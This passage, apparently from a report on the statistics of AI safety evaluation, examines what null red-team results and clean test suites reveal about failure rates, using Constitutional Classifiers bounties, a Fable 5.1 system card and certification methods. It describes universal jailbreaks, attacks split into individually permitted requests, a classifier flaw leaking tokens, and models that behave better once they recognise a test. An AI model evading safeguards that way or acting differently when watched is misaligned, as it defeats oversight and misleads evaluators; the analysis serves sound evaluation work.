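(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. Such differences in a judge's errors occur in practice. For example, two commonly used types of judge often misclassified a cautious style of answer peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

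### What a campaign that finds nothing is worth

A null result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the red team would have been more likely to find something if the system were unsafe. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, has put this into a formula. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign produces a harmful result against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so against an acceptable one. The evidence from one campaign that finds nothing is

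|log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))| bits.

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur calls the number of bits the procedure's *discrimination*. The table shows it for three hypothetical campaigns, and what a reader should believe after a null result if the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable beforehand. Kaur gives the rates in the first two rows as illustrations, and the third row adds a weak team.

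| Campaign | Finds harm in an unsafe model (q₁) | Finds harm in an acceptable model (q₀) | Evidence from one null result | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the two apart | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Finds harm in almost any model | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| Rarely finds anything | 10% | 1% | 0.14 bits | 48% |

The first two campaigns are equally good at breaking unsafe models, but a null result from the first gives more than five times as much evidence. The second campaign's team might count any mildly improper sentence as a failure. Such a team almost always finds one, so a null result is nearly as unlikely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. Five null results in a row from campaigns like this would give 2.92 bits of evidence, still less than one from the first kind.

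The formula also shows why a good campaign can replace a great many fixed prompts. Kaur compares the first campaign with a test suite on which an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. The suite would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide 3.17 bits. (What zero failures on such a suite can establish is the subject of the next section.)

To use the formula, a developer needs to know q₁, which requires a positive control. The developer gives the red team a model known to have the fault and sees whether the team finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the fault.

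A single control run isn't enough to estimate a rate, and several runs still leave it uncertain. If ten separate campaigns attack the faulty model and nine find the fault, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to 99.7%. With q₀ at 10%, a later null result could provide anywhere from 1 to 8.5 bits of evidence.

A positive control can also mislead. The planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Kaur notes that the measured q₁ will then be too high. The other rate, q₀, is even harder to measure because the developer needs a model known to be acceptable. If the developer has only an upper limit on q₀, using it in the formula gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

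The probabilities in the formula apply to whole campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial, because a wrong idea at the start can spoil all hundred. A second trial requires someone else to start over without seeing the first person's work. If a developer counted the hundred probes as separate trials at 3.17 bits each, one campaign that found nothing would seem to reduce the odds by a factor of 9^100.

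### Two attempts to break Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one kind of safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, in several large exercises, and the results differed. These classifiers are AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their main purpose is to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are attack strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry about these most because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

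In the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively participated. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the prototype answering all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic announced this result in *Constitutional Classifiers* in February 2025 and invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Four participants got through all eight questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

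| | Private exercise | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, chosen from 800 applicants | 339, from an open invitation |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated work | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader during the challenge |
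| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The systems differed too. The prototype was robust partly because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a refusal rate for the demonstration, but it describes an updated version of the classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. If the public attacked a similar version, they faced a much more permissive system.

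With so many differences, nobody can say which one mattered, and chance alone may explain the contrast. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the 4,720 hours of the private exercise would have produced none about 28% of the time. Counting the borderline case as a second success lowers this to 8%. These figures are rough, because hours of attack aren't independent trials and a rate based on one or two successes is very uncertain. Even so, the two results are compatible with the systems being equally hard to break.

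The result also depended on how long the demonstration ran. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and all four successes came in the last two. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it could have truthfully reported another null result for the same system.

The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. An attacker who wants the answers may not care whether they come from one jailbreak or several. HackerOne reports that two of the four winners used multiple jailbreaks, so the count is one, two or four depending on what the attacker needs. In the private exercise, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail mark. Cunningham and colleagues later described a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority of target queries", and all nine might qualify by that definition. Sharma and colleagues reply that the highest-scoring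 reports mostly exploited the grading, by turning questions into innocent-sounding ones or producing very long answers, and that many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

The private exercise included something close to a positive control. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the red teamers' prompts and ran them on a model without any safety training. Only about 16% succeeded, compared with 0.5% on the system with both classifiers. The classifiers clearly stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. But about five-sixths of the prompts failed even on the model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this was probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid being blocked. The number of prompts therefore overstates how severely the prompts tested the classifiers. The comparison also doesn't measure q₁, because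 it reused old prompts instead of having a team attack a system with a known flaw.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the way they had set up the system. After a classifier flagged an answer, users could still receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). The mistake also served as an accidental control, because the red teamers found a real flaw, which suggests that the exercise could detect at least some serious faults. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair for a claim about classifiers, but the mistake would still have affected a customer using the whole system.

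### The same system, different attackers

Later exercises make it easier to separate the effect of the attackers from that of the system. Cunningham and colleagues used a bug bounty with eight target questions to test successive designs. In one system with two stages of classifiers, participants sent 569,000 queries, and no single jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguards were the same in both cases, so the results differed because of who attacked them and how.

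These exercises give a crude estimate of how often such a bounty detects a universal jailbreak. Participants found four in the older design, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account, and one in its first replacement, after 100 hours. They missed the ones in the two-stage system. So the bounty succeeded in two of the three systems known to have universal jailbreaks. If that were the true rate, and if nobody can find a universal jailbreak where none exists, a null result would divide the odds that a system has one by three, which is about 1.6 bits of evidence. Three systems are far too few to rely on. The standard also varied, because Cunningham and colleagues counted the first five jailbreaks if they produced half the detail of an unguarded model, which is a lower standard than they describe for the two-stage system.

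Their final design also uses signals from inside the model. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no one found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. The bounty's results on the earlier systems suggest this is moderate evidence. It would be stronger if the experts who broke the two-stage system had also tried to break this one, with similar tools and time, and failed.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare the designs by the number of serious flaws per thousand queries. They count a flaw as serious if an attack gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

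| System | Serious flaws found | Queries | Flaws per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| First replacement | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The rate for the first replacement is less than half the rate for the older design, but it is based on only two flaws. If the designs were equally robust and every query had the same small chance of revealing a flaw, the replacement would show two or fewer of the 15 flaws about 25% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because people send queries in long connected series. Participants who try each idea a hundred times also lower the rate without making the system safer. The longer time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests that the replacement is more robust, but it comes from a single case.

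### From "universal" to "critical severity"

Anthropic's public claims about null results have changed as its tests have changed. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no red teamer had found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers to most of the questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. In a later summary of the same generation of classifiers, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

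In June 2026, the US government used export controls to limit access to Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that "no testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak" after thousands of hours of red teaming, but predicted that someone eventually would find one.

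The government had instead acted on a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor bypass because every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. The failure to find a universal jailbreak was consistent with the Amazon report, because it had not ruled out narrower jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

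Anthropic words the claim differently in the system card for Fable 5.1, which it has since followed with Fable 5.2, writing that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of five levels, starting at none, on a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover.

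The new wording is clearer in one way, because readers can look up the scale, but it is a weaker claim than the June statement. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to use. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find would get the lowest score for discoverability and might not rank as critical, so finding one wouldn't necessarily contradict the new wording. The scale doesn't apply to biological or chemical weapons.

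The card reports more than this headline. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of testing. That is about 2% of the work that went into the public demonstration of 2025, although professional testers may achieve more per hour. A second company sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. A third used an automated attacker on 200 chat questions and got useful information on two, neither of them among the 100 it classed as harmful.

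Trajectory Labs also reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided one was ordinary defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results alone, so it doesn't count these cases as safeguard failures. But someone who wanted to know whether Fable 5.1 can contribute to an attack would count at least the four that produced exploits.

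A severity rating can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. The statement about Fable 5.1 therefore depends on both the attacks that testers tried and the other tools attackers had in September 2026.

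## What can a test result say about inputs that were not tested?

Suppose a chatbot has passed every prompt in a safety test, and its developer wants to know how often it will fail after release. The developer must first use the test results to estimate the failure rate on other prompts from the same source, such as the same writers or the same prompt-generating program. Standard statistical methods work well for this and give a margin of error. The developer must then get from that estimate to the failure rate on the prompts that users will send, and testing more prompts from the original source doesn't help with this second step.

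### From the test items to similar ones

Generalized accuracy, unlike benchmark accuracy, includes the first step. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report that defines both terms, compares ways of estimating them using 22 language models and three popular benchmarks.

A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why generalized accuracy has the wider interval. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite population of possible questions. Scores then vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. If a developer asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

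(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between tries at the same question. Both terms matter for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so V drops out and only W/(nK) remains. Repeating the same questions can bring that close to zero, but the variance for generalized accuracy never falls below V/n.

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 200 questions and ten tries at each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 4.4 points for generalized accuracy.

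If a second model answers the same questions, and question difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.7 for generalized accuracy. A 4-point lead would then show that the first model is better on these 200 questions, but the second might do better on another 200 of the same kind. NIST notes this pattern among some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

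A developer can also use the formula to decide whether to add questions or repeat the existing ones. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeating questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

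### What a clean result rules out

Many safety tests end with no failures. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which can't be right, because a system that passes 520 prompts could still fail the next one.

A better method is to work out which failure rates would make a clean result surprising. If a system fails on a share p of prompts from some source, and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

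p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 520 prompts. This doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%.

The table uses figures from Kaur to show how often systems with different failure rates would pass tests of different sizes.

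| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 | Chance of passing 10,000 | Clean prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Passing every prompt in AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but weak evidence against one in 1,000, because a system that fails that often still has a 59% chance of passing them all. The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

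When failures are common enough, even a test with one failure can be reassuring. If a developer runs 520 prompts to find out whether a system fails 1% of the time or only 0.5%, and the system passes them all, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. If it fails once, they still fall by a factor of about 7, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. When the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, passing every prompt divides the odds of the higher rate by only 1.3, and a single failure multiplies them by about 1.5.

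The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. This regulator should approve the system only if the evidence cuts those odds by a factor of at least 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 test prompts with no failures. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

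These calculations assume that the developer didn't use the test prompts to improve the system. A developer who patches the chatbot after every failure and reruns the same 520 prompts will eventually get a clean result, even if the chatbot still fails often on new prompts. To use the formula after making changes, the developer needs new prompts.

### Related prompts

The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. If they come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the correction given earlier divides the number of prompts by 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

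Putting 274 into the formula for a clean result raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation and recommends a model in which each group of prompts has its own failure rate. Under that model, with the same group size and correlation, the limit is about 0.8%, and a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has about a 70% chance of passing, up from 59%. If all ten prompts in a group always gave the same result, the suite would be equivalent to 52 prompts and the limit would be 5.6%.

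A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. Miller calculated the effect of grouping on real tests, using results from Anthropic's models. One test, MGSM, contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the margin of error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and means that the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the margin was about three times as large. On another reading test, RACE-H, it grew by 10%. Prompts in a safety test may be more or less alike than the questions in these ability tests, so developers have to measure the correlation in their own results.

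### Deciding when to stop

Developers often check results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. The formula doesn't hold in that case, because it assumes that they chose the number of prompts in advance, and each check gives them another chance to stop when the results happen to look good. Developers also tend to fix the failures they find, so they may care less about the overall failure rate than about problems they haven't seen yet.

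*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses both difficulties by estimating the chance that the next session with a system will reveal a new *kind* of failure. The classic estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent reveal 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 1.2%.

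Li and colleagues use a method that gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. Statisticians explain it with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that new kinds of failure appear in fewer than 1% of sessions. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 1% after every session without a new kind of failure and shrinks to 1% of its value after a session with one. If the true chance of a new kind of failure in a session is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A developer who stops when the gambler reaches $20 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 1%.

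With no new failures, the gambler reaches that point after 302 sessions, close to the 299 in the table. But this bet is too aggressive for real testing, since a single new failure wipes out nearly all the money. Li and colleagues combine bets of every size that start at different times, so that the failures usually found early in testing don't cancel out a long run without failures later. On records of real coding sessions, their method gave lower upper limits than the classic approach, even though that approach allows only one look at the data.

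The developer has to decide which failures count as the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, so the result depends on judging the fixes correctly. If a fix causes new problems, the sessions recorded before it no longer describe the system. The method also requires sessions drawn at random from the deployment distribution, so it doesn't help with the second step when a developer has only a test suite.

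### From certified inputs to a certified share

A developer who has certified 80 out of 100 images has proved something about those 80, but a buyer may want to know what share of all similar images the developer could certify. Estimating that share still requires generalizing from the 100 tested images.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the average of its population. If a developer certifies s of m randomly chosen inputs, then with probability at least 1 − ψ, the share of the population that the same procedure would certify is at least

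s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)).

For ψ = 5% and m = 100, the square root is about 0.136, so certifying 80% of the sample guarantees only that at least 66% of the population could be certified. With 500 inputs, the guarantee rises to 74%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it covers many kinds of data, and an exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives about 72% and 77% instead. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.5. For that result, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least about 43% of photos from the same source could be certified, though any particular new photo still needs its own certificate.

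Zhou and colleagues studied language models doing classification tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story. They altered the prompts at random with typos or formatting changes. If a prompt is certified, the model still answers it correctly under at least 90% of these changes, so the population guarantee is 90% of the figure from Hoeffding's inequality, or about 60% when 80 out of 100 prompts are certified.

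Zhou and colleagues tested formatting changes on the model Qwen 8B after an adjustment meant to make its answers more stable. They could certify 55.7% of examples on average, but the guaranteed rate of correct answers on altered prompts from the same population was only 37.9%. They stress that their changes are random, not adversarial. Someone who looks for the most damaging typo may find one among the 10% of changes that the certificate allows to fail.

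### Why nothing follows about a different source

A chatbot could refuse every harmful request in English and comply with every one in Swahili. A developer who tested it only in English would never see a failure, whether the test had 520 prompts or 520 million. If all the harmful requests after release were in Swahili, the failure rate on harmful requests would rise from 0% in testing to 100% in use.

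Kaur generalizes this argument. If a system fails only on inputs that are rare in the test source but common in deployment, the test will probably find no failures, however high the failure rate in use. For example, if one in 10,000 prompts in the test source were in Swahili, a suite of 520 prompts would include no Swahili 95% of the time. A clean test result therefore places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the developer adds an assumption linking the test source to deployment.

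The simplest way to link test results to untested requests is to assume that future requests will resemble recent ones. A developer can then test the system on a random sample of recent traffic, as OpenAI does to estimate policy violations. If the system passes all 100,000 requests in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 30 per million, provided the test can detect failures. But such a sample can miss new uses, as can a test suite modelled on past use.

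### Correcting for a different mix

A developer who knows how the mix of requests differs between the test and deployment can correct for it by reweighting, which means replacing the test's shares with those of the deployment traffic in the formula from the first section. The hypothetical chatbot in that section failed on 1% of sensitive requests and 20% of hostile ones. If those types make up 0.9% and 0.1% of the traffic, failures on these two types amount to 0.029% of all requests.

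The other 99% of the traffic is ordinary requests. If the test includes none of them, reweighting can't estimate their failure rate, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.029% to over 99%. If 3,000 ordinary requests were added to the test and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1% for ordinary requests and about 0.13% overall, before allowing for sampling error in the other two types.

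Types of input that appear only a few times in the test are also a problem. Suppose half the traffic is in a language that accounts for 10 of 1,000 test prompts. Those 10 prompts then carry half the weight in an estimate of the overall failure rate. Even if the system passes all 10, its failure rate in that language could be as high as 26%, so failures in that language could make up 13% of all traffic.

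Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each type is the same in the test and in use. This is more plausible for narrow types than for broad ones like "hostile", but narrower types need more test data, and their shares of the traffic are harder to measure. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test and deployment have different mixes of tasks, but the extension works only if the developer knows how the mixes differ.

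### Limiting how far the inputs can move

Another possible link is that deployment inputs may be slightly altered versions of the test inputs, such as the same kinds of photo taken in different light. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, point out that many standard measures of the difference between two distributions become infinite or reach their maximum when the distributions don't overlap, however similar their inputs are. They instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the original inputs would have to move to match the new ones.

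Their method adds random noise to each input before the model sees it. As in randomized smoothing, the noisy versions of an input before and after a short move largely overlap, so the model's chance of being right can't change much. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most ε, the model's accuracy on them differs by at most ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

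ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point, as before. With σ = 0.5, an average shift of 0.1 can reduce accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, a shift of 0.25 by at most 20, and a shift of 1.0 by at most 68. A model with 90% accuracy on the original images would therefore keep at least 82% after an average shift of 0.1.

Because the limit is on the *average* distance, some inputs can move much further than others. The theorem holds whether every image moves by 0.1, for example, or one image in ten moves by 1.0 and the rest don't move. It also allows other ways of measuring distance. Kumar and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photos by changing their colour balance, hue and brightness. These changes can be large when measured pixel by pixel. For small shifts, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than the accuracy an undefended model achieved in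 tests.

The definition of distance also restricts what the theorem can cover. If distance means a change in colour, two photos are infinitely far apart unless recolouring one produces the other. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee if the deployment distribution includes street scenes absent from the original one. The distance between images with different correct labels is also infinite, so the theorem can cover stop signs that look different but not a change in how often they appear. If the share of stop signs rises from 10% to 11%, some of the old images would have to change labels to produce the new mix, and the theorem gives no useful limit.

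A developer also needs some reason to believe that the distance is below ε. A limit on how much a camera's colours can drift might give them one. For a chatbot, it is hard even to choose a suitable measure of distance, since replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal* methods guarantee an average error rate on new inputs without a model of how the inputs are distributed. They require the new input and the developer's calibration inputs to be *exchangeable*, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input is then no more likely to be unusual than any calibration input.

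*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses this to make certification cheaper. Its *proxy certificate* approves an image if the classifier is confident enough about a single noisy copy. To choose the confidence threshold, a developer does the following:

1. Collect a few hundred images like those the system will receive. They don't need labels.
2. Run the full smoothing procedure, with about 2,000 noisy copies, on each image to see whether it can certify the image at the chosen radius.
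3. Set the threshold so that the proxy rarely approves an image that the full procedure couldn't certify.

The goal is that, over many future images, at most 5% receive approval and also have a label that an attacker changed. Since an attacker can alter an image before the proxy sees it, the developer has to aim for a lower rate on unaltered images. For noise of σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.12, the target is 2.97%. If the proxy wrongly approves k of n calibration images, the rule is

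(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 2.97%,

where the added 1 allows for the possibility that the next image is a mistake too. With 500 calibration images, k can be at most 13.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full procedure. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were for choosing the label.

The 5% is an average over all images, so the risk for a particular group can be higher. The table shows results for some CIFAR-10 classes at a radius of 0.12, averaged over 500 random choices of calibration images. "Wrongly approved" means the full procedure couldn't certify the image, although the image may still have been robust.

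| Class | Approved | Wrongly approved, as a share of all images | Wrongly approved, as a share of approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 6.0% |

The average meets the 2.97% target, but four of the ten classes exceed it, including deer and trucks. If the system received only pictures of trucks, the same proof would guarantee a limit of about 5.7% instead of 5%. At a radius of 0.25, the limit for trucks would be about 7.5%.

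The last column matters most to someone who has just received an approval. About one in eight approved pictures of deer lacked a full certificate, compared with one in 26 approved pictures of ships. The guarantee doesn't limit this figure, because it covers mistakes as a share of all images, including those the proxy rejects.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration images, so a developer with one set may get a higher rate of wrong approvals than the average. In the CIFAR-10 test, the rate had a mean of 2.80% and a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points with 500 calibration images, compared with 1.99% and 1.92 points with 50.

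A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this takes more data. At a radius of 0.5, the target falls to 0.41%, and a developer needs at least 244 images before the rule allows any approvals, so ten classes would need at least 2,440. If the inputs change over time, the developer can recalibrate on a few hundred recent ones, but the old guarantee doesn't cover images that arrive between the change and the recalibration.

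### Passing for the wrong reason

Developers may also argue that the system's good behaviour has a cause that will still be present in deployment. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb because it recognises the danger should also refuse when the question is in the past tense, in another language or part of a role play, but one that has learned to refuse certain wordings may not. Kaur recommends testing reworded versions of the same requests, and comparing how often familiar attacks and new kinds of attack succeed.

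A system can also pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to carry out the unsafe action. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones. They showed each agent hundreds of moments when its next action could be risky, such as a payment screen that appears before a download, and recorded whether it took the safe action, took the unsafe one, or did nothing relevant.

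One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing relevant in 71.5%. When it did take a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time. If its users have simpler apps that it can operate, or if an update makes it better at reading screens, it could avoid the unsafe action less often, with the rate falling from 90.5% towards 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the unsafe action slightly less often, in 89.6% of cases, but took the safe action in 62.0%, so its result gives a better reason to expect safe choices on other screens.

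A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. All the results then depend on whether the model recognised the test. Kaur argues that this limits how much the whole test can reveal, because the answers are no longer independent evidence about behaviour in use. If the model always behaves well once it recognises a test, 10,000 safe answers give no more evidence about its behaviour in use than one.

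### Why attackers break most of the links

Statistical guarantees of this kind apply to inputs chosen without regard to where the system fails. Attackers look for inputs that make it fail and send those. If a flaw affects one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who finds the flaw can use it in every request and publish it for others to use.

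Attackers can quickly make a limit based on past traffic obsolete. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 recent requests, finds no failures, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate of 30 per million requests. The next day someone posts a jailbreak that works half the time, and soon one request in 1,000 uses it. The system now fails 500 times per million requests. The calculation was correct for the sampled traffic, but attackers have since changed the traffic. Reweighting has the same problem, because the developer would need to know in advance how common each attack would become.

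The Wasserstein guarantee allows for attackers, as long as the average change across all inputs stays below ε. But we may learn little about the attacks themselves from an average over all users. If 1% of images come from attackers who move each one by 10, and nobody alters the rest, the average shift is 0.1. The theorem then limits the loss of accuracy to 8 percentage points. The guarantee would still hold if every attack succeeded, because that could reduce accuracy by only 1 point.

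The proxy certificate protects against an attacker who alters a given image, but not against one who chooses which image to alter. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly assumes that the adversary does not control the distribution of unaltered inputs. In the CIFAR-10 test at a radius of 0.12, most wrong approvals were for images that scored just above the confidence threshold. In the score range where wrong approvals were most common, the proxy wrongly approved 10% to 11% of images, compared with 0.1% in the top tenth of scores. An attacker who can submit any image would start with those that score just above the threshold.

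Computing an ordinary certificate for each new image avoids this problem, because the proof doesn't depend on where the image came from. The limits described earlier still apply.

Developers can treat attackers as a population and sample from it, counting each red-team campaign as one trial. If 20 independent teams attack a system and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such team would succeed is 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 campaigns, all of them failures. If each team did have a 1% chance, a hundred teams attacking after release would have a 63% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that later attackers have the same skills, tools and time as those in the test.

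## How do results about test data come to be read as facts about the system?

People can read a test result as a claim about the whole system, without anyone stating the assumption that links the two, because one sentence can have several meanings. "The chatbot is 99% safe" could mean that it passed 990 of 1,000 test prompts, that it will handle about 99% of users' requests acceptably, or that people can rely on it.

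Chouldechova and colleagues separate these meanings in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by comparing red teaming with a clinical trial. In their example, researchers randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on the new one are alive. A *descriptive* claim describes what happened to these patients. An *inferential* claim extends the result to other patients, and an *evaluative* claim is a judgement about the treatment. The table applies the same distinction to the chatbot.

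| Kind of claim | Clinical trial | Safety test | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | In the trial, 65% survived on the new treatment and 40% on the standard one | The chatbot passed 990 of 1,000 prompts | Someone misjudged or miscounted the outcomes |
| Inferential | Other patients would also survive more often on the new treatment | The chatbot would respond acceptably to about 99% of users' requests | Chance, or a test group unlike the people or requests outside it |
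| Evaluative | The new treatment is better | The chatbot is safe | Survival, or the pass rate, leaves out something important |

Enrolling more patients in a clinical trial reduces the role of chance, but it can't show that survival is all that matters. The new treatment might have terrible side effects or cost more than most patients can pay. Safety tests can have the same problem. In the paper's deliberately absurd example, a tester counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure the rate of such responses precisely and learn nothing about safety. Most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, which is far more sensible but misses a software agent that deletes files while carrying out a harmless request.

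### Claims without a quantity

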